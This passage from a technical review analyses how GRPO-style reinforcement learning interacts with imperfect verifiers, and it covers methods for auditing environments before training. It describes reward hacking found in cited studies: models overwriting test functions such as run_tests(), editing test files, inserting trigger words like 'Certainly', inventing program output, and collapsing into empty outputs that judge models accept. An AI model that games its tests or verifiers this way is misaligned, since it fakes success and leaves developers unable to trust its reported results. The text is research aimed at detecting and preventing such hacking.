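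*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of zero-variance groups the advantage collapse rate and reports rates of 28 to 45% in GRPO runs on math problems. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found that zero-variance groups made up 30 to 99% of a batch in two runs. It explains that they are most common early in a run, when the model fails every attempt at many problems, and near the end, when it passes every attempt. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) trained agents to operate phone apps and found that the collapse was worst among groups whose mean reward was close to 1.

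He and colleagues also found that the collapse rate early in a run explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy across 245 configurations. But the configurations differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, all of which could affect accuracy directly. The rate is also less useful for studying hacking because it doesn't distinguish groups in which every response fails from groups in which every response passes.

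### What centring and standardising maximise

An update with centred advantages follows $\nabla p$ on average, apart from the constant factor $(K-1)/K$. In a very large group the sample standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and standardising divides by it:

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

To find out what this update maximises, one needs a function of $p$ whose derivative is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The function is $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, because

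$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1-p}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive this objective for GRPO, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives a short proof similar to the one above. Statisticians have long used the same transformation to give proportions a constant variance.

The arcsine is steep at low $p$. Raising $p$ from 0 to 1% adds 0.20 to it, while raising $p$ from 50% to 51% adds only 0.02. In the large-group limit, the first percentage point on a prompt the model could not pass before therefore counts ten times as much as a point near 50%, whether it comes from a hack or a correct solution.

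Real groups are smaller, and the effect is weaker in them. Within one group, the weight on GRPO's update is the group's own standard deviation, as Bay and Yearick point out, so the number that GRPO divides by also scales its update. Averaging over the possible numbers of passes gives the exact expected signal in the toy case:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\binom{K}{k}p^k(1-p)^{K-k}\,\frac{\sqrt{k(K-k)}}{K}$$

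| Acceptance rate | Informative groups, $K=16$ | Centred signal | Standardised signal, $K=16$ | Standardised signal, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 15% | 0.010 | 0.037 | 0.099 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 56% | 0.048 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| 0.50 | almost 100% | 0.250 | 0.484 | 0.500 |

With centring, a prompt at $p = 0.01$ gets 4% of the signal of a prompt at $p = 0.5$. Standardising raises this to about 8% in groups of 16, 13% in groups of 64, and 20% in very large groups. The arcsine therefore overstates how much GRPO strengthens the signal from rare passes at ordinary group sizes, but becomes more accurate as the groups grow.

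Bay and Yearick checked the formulas in a simulation with groups of 8, in which each of 6,000 prompts had its own adjustable log-odds. Prompts with acceptance rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 supplied 17.0% of the learning signal under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. After 150 steps, the mean pass rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts had risen to 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Part of that gap may be due to step size, since at equal learning rates GRPO's update is at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's on every prompt. The simulation also leaves out transfer between prompts, which can spread a hack from one task to another in a real model.

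*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO maximises an increasing function of the acceptance rate for groups of any size. Centring and standardising therefore have the same end point, a model whose every response passes, but the model improves on the prompts in a different order under each.

### Standardising as an adaptive step size

Ge and colleagues make the best theoretical case for dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. An optimiser's safe step length depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes along the step. A common rule is to make the step inversely proportional to the curvature. Ge and colleagues prove that a prompt's curvature is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$ at the current weights, and at most a constant times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ throughout a neighbourhood about the size of one step. Dividing the gradient by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$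 therefore takes longer steps on prompts where the bound on curvature is lower.

If gradients from different prompts do not interfere, GRPO has a better guaranteed convergence rate than plain policy gradients whenever the average standard deviation over the run stays below 0.4. A run in which every prompt had an acceptance rate between 0.2 and 0.8 would not meet that condition. In experiments on two sets of math problems, standardising within groups beat both centring and batch-wide scaling for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with most of the advantage appearing in the middle of training. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

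The theory assumes exact gradients and the true standard deviation. At $p = 0.01$ the true standard deviation is 0.10, but the estimate from a group of 16 responses is 0 if none passes and 0.25 if one does, so the step size only roughly matches the curvature. The theory also assumes that each prompt has only one accepted response, so it doesn't cover a hack competing with a correct answer. A long step where the objective is flat is safe in the sense that the acceptance rate will go up. If the only accepted response is a hack, the longer step makes the hack common sooner.

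### Are group advantages biased?

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the true advantage as the reward minus $p$ and compares it with the centred advantage in informative groups only. On hard prompts, with $p$ below 0.5, the centred advantage is too low on average, and on easy prompts it is too high. This bias comes from selection. Dropping the groups in which every response failed, for example, leaves groups whose mean reward is above $p$ on average.

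At $p = 0.01$ with 16 responses, the mean reward in informative groups is 0.067. A pass therefore gets an advantage of about +0.93 instead of its true +0.99, while a failure gets −0.07, almost seven times its true −0.01. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes the same asymmetry and concludes that dropping zero-variance groups teaches a model to avoid the failures it has seen more than to repeat its rare successes. That conclusion compares single responses, though. Within each informative group, the advantages still sum to zero, so the large positive advantage of a single pass balances the small negative advantages of the 15 failures.

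The trainer's handling of zero-variance groups determines whether this biases training. If the trainer keeps them in the average as zeros, they exactly offset the excess, and the expected centred gradient is correct up to the constant factor. Correcting the advantages in the informative groups would then introduce a bias.

Yang and colleagues correct them using a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy. On prompts where a group does worse than that estimate, their method enlarges the advantages of passes and shrinks those of failures. With an estimate of 0.6 and one pass in 16, it multiplies the pass's advantage by 1.71 and each failure's by 0.58, before an overall scaling. The method improved accuracy on math benchmarks. On a prompt that the model can pass only by hacking, it would give more weight to a hack that GRPO already favours heavily.

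### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (2025) discards zero-variance groups. The trainer samples more prompts than it needs, drops those on which every response passed or every response failed, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *DAPO* introduced this method, called dynamic sampling, because the share of all-pass prompts kept rising during training, which left fewer prompts to learn from. With dynamic sampling, the model reached the same performance sooner.

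*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter confines training to problems of medium difficulty. But plain GRPO also learns nothing from the groups the filter discards, so this imbalance exists without the filter. When fresh prompts replace the discarded ones, hard prompts supply the same share of informative groups as before, so the update keeps its average direction but becomes larger and less noisy.

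Dynamic sampling requires more sampled responses. Le and colleagues compared it with plain GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, using the 2024 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. With the same number of sampled responses, dynamic sampling scored 12.1% and plain GRPO scored 28.3%. With the same number of gradient steps, dynamic sampling scored 27.1% but needed three to five times as many responses.

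When every response to a prompt earns its reward through a hack, dynamic sampling discards the group, so training neither reinforces nor corrects the hack on that prompt. It fills the batch instead with prompts on which some responses still fail, which may be those where the hack is not yet universal. This keeps the update from weakening as more prompts saturate, as it would under plain GRPO. Where honest attempts mostly fail, the update makes them less likely and the hack more likely.

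The risk grows when a trainer keeps sampling the same prompt until something passes. If a hack has a probability of 1%, getting an informative group would take an average of 6.7 groups of 16, or about 108 responses. If the task is broken and no correct solution can pass, the trainer keeps sampling until it finds a hack, then reinforces it. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes larger sampling budgets for harder prompts, which helps with tasks that are hard but sound but makes finding a hack more likely on broken ones. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* instead puts more weight on prompts with a low or even zero success rate, so it would also favour a rare hack.

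Another option is to choose prompts by their predicted chance of yielding an informative group, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) does while gradually moving towards harder targets. The prediction is based on past rewards, so if a hack starts to work on a prompt the model had always failed, that prompt's predicted chance rises and it may be chosen more often.

### Learning from groups with equal rewards

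Other methods keep the zero-variance groups and give them advantages from another source. Le and colleagues' RL-ZVP gives each token in an all-pass group a positive advantage proportional to the model's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. In an all-fail group, every advantage is negative or zero, and the tokens with the highest entropy get the smallest penalty. Average accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than with GRPO for the smaller of two models and 5.2 points higher for the larger.

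AVSPO, a method from He and colleagues, adds virtual rewards to a group before standardising it. If all 16 responses in a group pass and 64% of the batch's groups have collapsed, AVSPO would add 13 virtual rewards spaced evenly between 0 and 1. The mean drops to 0.78, and each of the 16 real responses gets an advantage of +0.73. The virtual rewards have no text attached, so the matching negative advantages don't apply to any response. AVSPO's accuracy was 4 to 6 points higher than GRPO's.

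In a group of only hacks, AVSPO and RL-ZVP both raise the probability of every hack, whereas GRPO would leave them unchanged. The effect is milder over many groups. If all responses to a prompt pass, AVSPO gives them the same positive advantage, and the resulting updates cancel on average across everything the model might write, by the same proof that shows a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. Groups full of hacks move the model towards hacking, groups with correct responses move it back, and the balance shifts only by chance. RL-ZVP's updates also cancel on average, because it scales them by entropy, which depends on the text so far and not on the token the model picks next.

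The cancellation fails if the trainer divides each response's loss by its length, as the objectives in both papers do. With equal advantages, the policy gradient then maximises the expected value of one over the length. A prompt whose responses all pass therefore trains the model to write shorter responses, which again favours short hacks. Neither paper tested a faulty verifier.

On prompts where some responses still fail, the all-pass groups push the model away from failures and towards whatever passes. *EchoRL* has the same limitation, because it selects useful passages from all-pass groups but relies on the verifier to decide which responses succeeded. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) changes the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are, on prompts that no longer give a signal. On a hacked prompt, more variety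 might bring back honest attempts. Correct attempts would receive the same reward as the hack and incorrect ones would fail, so the renewed signal would favour any response that passes. If honest attempts seldom succeed, that would mostly be the hack.

### When nearly every response passes

Once every response passes, only the mix of hacks and correct responses can still change, and both receive the same reward. At a pass rate of $p = 0.99$, most groups of 16 with any variation in reward contain a single failure. GRPO gives that failure an advantage of −3.75 and each pass an advantage of +0.25. If the failure was an honest attempt and the passes were hacks, the update makes honest attempts even rarer.

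*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* shows what happens to the true reward in such a run. The task was to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. The exact reward measured how well the stated reasons matched those that had determined the decision. One of the degraded verifiers, called outcome-only, checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. A 4-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on such explanations, trained against this verifier for 150 steps with one group of 8 responses per step.

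The model nearly always named the right decision, so the verifier's reward reached 1.000 almost at once. On 137 of the 150 steps, all eight rewards were equal, so the trainer skipped the update. An acceptance rate of about 98.9% would be enough to produce that many skipped updates. The true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.714, with a standard error of 0.024, so the fall may be chance. The model missed an improvement larger than this fall, since two control runs trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

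In a second implementation, the trainer skipped 113 of 150 updates. The verifier's reward looked saturated with both random seeds, but the final true reward was 0.019 below the control with one seed and 0.094 below it with the other. The few remaining updates can evidently do harm that doesn't appear in the verifier's reward, though two seeds are too few to tell how often this happens.

Two runs with a different verifier in the same study had more signal but ended with lower true reward, which fell to 0.667 in one and 0.639 in the other. Training skipped 68 updates in the first run and 51 in the second. The verifier rewarded explanations for citing enough facts to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad. In one late example, it cited eight facts where three mattered. Across all the study's verifiers, damage grew roughly with how often the verifier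 preferred the worse of two explanations, multiplied by the share of steps with any variance in reward. The outcome-only run lost about twice as much as this rule predicts, and the rule's constants did not carry over to the second implementation.

The rewards in a group can also be equal because every response does badly. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a blog post, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write 20-character summaries, with a reward that fell by one for every character above or below the target. The model instead began to fill its whole output limit with random numbers. All eight responses in a group then had the same length and the same low reward, so learning from the reward stopped before the run covered 1% of the data. This was more a collapse than a hack, because the random numbers never earned a high reward.

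That run included a KL penalty, which was the only term left in the objective after the collapse. The optimiser reduced the distance from the original model, but the reward stayed flat for the rest of the run. In a run saturated with hacks, a KL penalty would likewise be the only term affecting the balance between hacks and correct responses, unless a strong verifier checks some of the passes and makes their rewards differ again. The penalty favours accepted responses to which the reference model assigned higher probability, which helps if that model rarely hacked. But the penalty also brings back failures, and as it does, the reward gradient returns and pushes towards every response that passes, including hacks.

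## Checking the verifier and the environment before training

Rewards do not show whether a policy is hacking the verifier during a run, so the best time to look for the verifier's errors is before the run starts. Every verifier makes some errors, and whether the policy can learn to cause them matters more than how many there are.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random verifier errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct, as when a grading service returns the wrong verdict one time in ten. Systematic errors depend on the prompt or the text of the response. For example, the three tests in the median example always accept the function that works only for lists of odd length. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but it can change the chance of a random error only by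 changing whether its response is correct.

### Random errors and the index J

Let $t$ be the true-positive rate, the chance that the verifier accepts a correct response, and $f$ the false-positive rate, the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct response earns $t$ on average and an incorrect one earns $f$. The gap is

$$J = t - f$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. If the policy is correct with probability $c$, its acceptance rate is

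$$p = tc + f(1-c) = f + Jc$$

Random errors leave $t$ and $f$ fixed while the policy changes, so $\nabla p = J\,\nabla c$.

A verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones has $J = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. If a model improves from 30% to 40% correct, its pass rate rises from 41% to 48%, a gain of 7 points instead of 10. The expected gradient therefore points the same way as with a perfect verifier but is only 70% as long. At $J = 0$, the verifier accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often, and the model drifts at random. When $J$ is negative, as with a verifier that accepts 40% of correct responses and 60% of incorrect ones, training makes correct responses less common.

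In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified version of GRPO and conclude that accuracy approaches 100% for any positive $J$ and zero for any negative $J$, so noise that leaves $J$ positive affects only the speed of learning. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards. As predicted, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

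Standardising the rewards keeps the direction of the expected update but changes its size. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that random errors multiply the standardised gradient by $J$ and by the ratio of the true rewards' standard deviation to that of the noisy rewards. With $J = 0.7$ as above, and a prompt that the model solves half the time, this ratio is close to 1 and 70% of the update remains. On a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, only 36% remains. False passes raise that prompt's acceptance rate from 5% to 23.5%, which nearly doubles the standard deviation, so GRPO gives it much less of the extra weight that it normally gives hard prompts.

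False passes also add noise on prompts that the model cannot solve. A perfect verifier would reject every response to such a prompt, so the prompt would cause no update. With a false-positive rate of 20%, 97% of groups of 16 contain at least one false pass. The resulting updates cancel on average if the errors are random. However, dynamic sampling keeps these groups because their rewards differ, so they can fill up a batch.

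### How much random noise does training tolerate?

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of the strongest cases, Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives an average $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they inverted 30%, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4, and the theory predicts only slower learning.

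The type of error also matters. In Rad and colleagues' experiments at $J = 0.3$, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without noise. Plesner and colleagues, also covered in the survey, found that flipping 10% of individual rewards reduced performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping the rewards of whole groups reduced it by less than 2 points even at a rate of 15%. This may be because, in GRPO, a single flipped reward in a group of 16 failures gets the maximum advantage of 3.75, whereas flipping all 16 leaves the rewards equal and causes no update.

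With a KL penalty, noise in the verifier can lower the model's final accuracy instead of only slowing training. The noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty, so the model settles closer to its starting point. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that accuracy then stays below what clean rewards would achieve, however long training runs.

If the error rates are known, a trainer can correct each reward:

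$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{J}$$

If the verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones, the corrected reward is 1.14 for an accepted response and −0.29 for a rejected one. The average is then 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. Standardising cancels this correction, as it does any rescaling of a pass/fail reward. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the group's standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without noise. If advantages are only centred, the correction multiplies each one by $1/J$, where $J$ is the difference between the two acceptance rates. If the trainer uses AdamW and the same error rates for every prompt, this mainly weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

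They tested the method on grade-school maths problems, using learned reward models as verifiers. To estimate the error rates, they set aside a fifth of the problems and altered numbers in half of the correct answers. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points with centred advantages, and the full correction added 2.7 and 2.8 points with GRPO. But correcting the reward alone should have changed nothing under GRPO, and accuracy still fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. Chance differences between runs may therefore be as large as the gains reported for GRPO.

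In any case, a correction that depends only on the verdict cannot help against hacks.

### Systematic errors: delay, plateau or collapse

If errors depend on the text, $t$ and $f$ change as the policy changes, and the gradient of the acceptance rate has two more terms:

$$\nabla p = J\,\nabla c + c\,\nabla t + (1-c)\,\nabla f$$

The last term rewards the policy for making its incorrect responses more acceptable to the verifier, which is the incentive to hack. Its weight, $1-c$, is largest when the model is rarely correct.

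Egashira and colleagues measured the consequences by training two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add several decimal numbers, a task for which a program can compute the exact answer. They trained mainly with DAPO. With a perfect verifier, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then added one kind of error at a time to the verifier.

Systematic false negatives only delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models learned to avoid the format and then improved almost as usual. Even rejecting every answer in English did not stop them, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector.

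Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the true one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every response then passed, and accuracy stalled below its usual level. In other runs, the verifier accepted every response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the clean run. The model put "Certainly" in front of otherwise normal working, but in the "python" run it wrote code and then made up the output.

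To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues compute a conditional advantage. They take the responses that contain the trigger, score them with the perfect verifier, and average their standardised advantages. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are more often correct than the others in their groups. Common triggers led to collapse when this value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rarer triggers with a negative value tended to die out. The phrases they considered appeared in 5 to 15% of the untrained model's responses, so the experiment doesn't cover an exploit that occurs once in a thousand attempts.

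Neither the initial error rate nor the initial $J$ predicts these outcomes. If a verifier accepts all correct responses and also the 5% of incorrect ones that contain some word, $J$ starts at 0.95 but falls to zero once every incorrect response contains the word. Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of accepted wrong answers, keeping only those on one side of the true value. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the models ended up worse, probably because the verifier now rewarded consistently guessing too high or too low.

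### Errors that a whole group shares

People often assume that comparing several responses to the same prompt averages out the verifier's mistakes. This works only if the mistakes are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers to maths problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B and scored them with rule-based checkers. The errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. The usual formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent responses:

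$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} = 1.7$$

Errors were strongly correlated when answers were fractions, roots or symbolic expressions, but the correlation was near zero for stray units. Part of the correlation may come from prompt difficulty, because pooling easy and hard prompts produces a correlation even if the errors on each prompt are independent. Xin did not separate this effect from dependence between errors on the same prompt.

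With centred advantages, correlated errors add noise but need not bias the update. If the advantages are also standardised, correlation alone can reverse the expected update, as Gupta (2026) shows with a constructed example in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*. A policy chooses between action A, which always earns 0.9, and action B, which calls a tool and earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A is better on average, so training should make B less likely. To save computing time, the system runs the tool once per group and gives every response that chose B the same result.

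B's reward is 0.1 higher than A's when the tool succeeds and 0.9 lower when it fails. Each group contains only two reward values, so standardising makes both gaps equally large. B has the higher reward in 80% of groups, so the update favours it. The table gives the expected update when the policy picks A and B equally often. A positive number means B becomes more likely.

| Responses per group | Standardised, separate tool runs | Standardised, one shared run | Centred, either way |
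|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.112 | +0.278 | −0.022 |
| 16 | +0.006 | +0.290 | −0.023 |
| 64 | −0.079 | +0.298 | −0.025 |

In groups of 8 and 16, standardising favours the worse action even with separate runs, so sharing causes the reversal only in larger groups. The effect also depends on A earning a fixed reward of 0.9. If each response choosing A instead independently earned 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the expected update in a very large group would be almost exactly zero. Gupta trained no language model, and the tool's results in this example are not verifier errors. But the same algebra applies when a system stores a judge model's verdict and reuses it for the whole group. A trainer can avoid the problem by getting a fresh verdict for each response or by using centred advantages.

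### Why did random rewards improve maths scores?

A reward that ignores the response has $J = 0$, so training on it should not improve the model. But in 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on problems from the 2025 AIME.

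Shao and colleagues attribute the result to ratio clipping, which they say amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in code. Clipping can favour existing tendencies because it affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. Suppose the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is capped at 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the cap, since its ratio cannot exceed 1.11. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach it, after which a positive advantage contributes no gradient. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping removes more of the upward pushes on rare tokens than on common ones. This effect requires several gradient steps per batch, since all ratios start at 1.

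Later work disputes this account. One reply attributes the results to contamination. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Another reply argues that the effect of clipping is too small to provide the training signal and that the model's initial strength matters more, since some models outside the Qwen family also improved. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

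A rising benchmark score doesn't show that the verifier works. A short control run with random rewards, scored on problems newer than the model, shows how much of the gain depends on the verifier.

### Reading the false positives

Someone has to read individual outputs that the verifier passed, because average error rates do not show whether a policy can exploit the errors. These outputs should come from the model that will be trained, on the tasks it will see in training. If 1% of passed outputs are hacks, a reader needs to read about 300 passed outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one hack.

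Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested a way to choose which tasks' tests to inspect before training that takes little compute. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extension called MBPP+ has about 105. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The counts predicted well which tasks would reward such programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of these false passes.

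Passes that fail a stricter test still need to be read, because the stricter test can be wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 apparent false passes rewarded in the main set of runs and found that only 48% were incorrect code. Many of the others had failed because of flaws in the extra tests.

The false passes did little measurable harm in these runs, which trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps. In the main model, they inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower than after training on the extra tests. The rate of false passes did not grow. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had no single trick to learn. This agrees with *Wrong the Same Way*, where hacking increased with the number of prompts on which one exploit worked. The most important errors to look for are therefore those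 that many prompts share. Gupta and Joshi mention a maths checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more, an error that a policy could use on every such problem.

Rejected responses are also worth checking. In one audit covered in the survey, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. If the verifier rejects every correct solution to a task, training on that task can reinforce only hacks.

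Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on two large models for agent tasks, describes a way to automate this reading. A coding agent attempts each software task four times. An auditing agent then gets the task, the tests, the reference solution and full records of the four attempts. It works out what a correct solution requires, judges each attempt, and compares its judgement with the reward. Disagreements mark possible false positives and false negatives. For tasks with a reference solution, Xiaomi also reran the tests eight times to find any with unstable results.

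### Removing answers and closing exploits

Tests of the code cannot catch an agent that copies the official fix, so the developer has to remove the fix from the environment. Xiaomi found that leftovers from building the environment can reveal the solution, so it deletes build logs, test outputs, old patches, compiled files and caches that might contain it. It also keeps the project's Git history only up to the commit where the agent starts, which closes the leak that Gui described.

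An agent with internet access can download the answer even after local copies are removed. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter coding agent that looked up the reference solution in the Git history and fetched the original source code from the internet in several ways. They disabled Git, hid its data from the agent, and blocked all network connections except those to approved services. Xiaomi also isolates its environments from the network but leaves the earlier Git history readable. Keeping that history is closer to how programmers work but requires more careful cleaning.

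He, Zhang and colleagues also had to discard many of the tasks in their source dataset. Of the 59,136 tasks, 18,033 had no problem statement and 1,265 lacked the code version the agent was supposed to work on. They ran the untrained model four times on each remaining candidate, dropped tasks that it always solved, and kept about 5,000 with mixed results. They then added 1,000 tasks on which every attempt had failed. Leaked answers should be removed before this filtering, because otherwise a copied solution counts as a success. Tasks that the model always fails need the closest check, because a hack on one of them is likely to be the only pass in its group.

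Checking for known leaks will miss some exploits, so Xiaomi had a separate agent attack each prepared environment, starting from exploits seen in early runs and searching for new ones. The agent found many that the developers had not seen during training and had missed in their cleaning. The developers kept fixing exploits and rerunning the agent until it found none that worked in any environment. For tasks in which an agent edits files or databases, they also wrote fake solutions that looked right but did not complete the task, and added checks for unrelated changes.

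Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of responses throughout Xiaomi's final run, but at about 25,000 responses per step, that could still mean up to 500 hacks per step. The percentage includes only hacks that Xiaomi's auditing detected. Xiaomi had also trained the model on corrected examples of the model's own hacks and set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero, so the result doesn't show how much the cleaning contributed. Gupta and Joshi cite more direct evidence from an evaluation of agents, where stronger graders reduced successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

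### When the verifier is itself a model

Many tasks have no test to run, so another language model judges the responses. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges have approved responses that were just a colon, and that in one training run 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another set of runs, 5 of 10 collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Before training, a developer should at least test the judge on empty responses, single symbols and typical opening phrases. Training the judge to reject known tricks helps, but a new search still found phrases that such judges accepted 9 to 31% of the time.

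A rubric lists criteria for each prompt, which gives the judge narrower questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and science questions. They used two verifiers, the weak and cheap GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models provided the reference judgements.

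Before training, the researchers compared the verifiers with the panel on 1,000 prompts in each field. The weak verifier wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science, and the strong one about 5% in both. These are shares of all judgements, so they cannot serve as the false-positive rate in the formula for $J$. During training, the researchers took the criteria that a verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

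Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion (36% of cases), credited something the answer only implied (35%), or accepted a related but different point (29%). Splitting a criterion with several requirements into separate criteria would be a sensible way to address the most common mistake, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it.

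A stronger verifier cannot fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Gupta and Joshi found that, even after training with the strong verifier, judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model while judges who did not see it preferred the original model on 78% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A developer can look for such gaps before training by sampling several answers to each prompt, ranking them with and without the rubric, and reading the answers whose ranks differ most.

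## Judging whether and when a rare exploit will take over

Even a carefully cleaned environment may contain an exploit that the untrained model uses once in a thousand responses. Developers then have to judge whether reinforcement learning will make the exploit the model's usual response, and after how many training steps. Two public environments make this easier to study because, in both, a program can distinguish hacks from correct responses.

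### Two open test environments

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, used 992 medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. As in Li and colleagues' programming environment, the model can define its own test function, which the grader runs instead of the real one. The prompt mentions the function's name, run_tests(), only in passing. A response earns 3 points if the tests pass and 0.5 for correct formatting.

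Before training, Qwen3-4B replaced the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on 16 prompts per step, with 16 responses to each. In every run, hacks outnumbered correct responses after about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model hacked in 79% of its responses to new problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but still replaced the tests. The new problems used other function names, such as verify_answer, so the model had learned more than to write one fixed name. Some of its test functions returned without testing anything, and others printed the results instead of checking them. In a single run where the prompt explained that the function checks the solution with assertions, the final hack rate was only about 21%, so the wording of the prompt may matter too.

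The environment in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is built around a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file, and it can edit both. The training reward depends on whether the test file returns True. A second check, which training never uses, identifies hacks by comparing the model's expression with the original numbers and target.

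Of eight models trained directly in this environment, only two learned to hack. The researchers then added a step before reinforcement learning, in which they fine-tuned models on solutions by o4-mini, a stronger model. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. They kept every solution that passed the test file, a common way to filter such data, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples were hacks.

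That was enough to change the outcome for several models. Their hack rates were close to zero after fine-tuning, but they learned to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, ended with a hack rate of 96%. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the run, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. This is good evidence that the bad examples caused the hacking, even though there were fewer than 200 of them. Llama-3.1-8B, however, hardly ever hacked even after being fine-tuned on them.

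Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20% were hacks. Hacking began latest when 5% of the examples were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hack rate of about 80% with all three proportions, although it had stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on the larger dataset. The 5% dataset contained 100 hacks, fewer than the larger dataset, so the proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number.

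### The odds of finding an exploit

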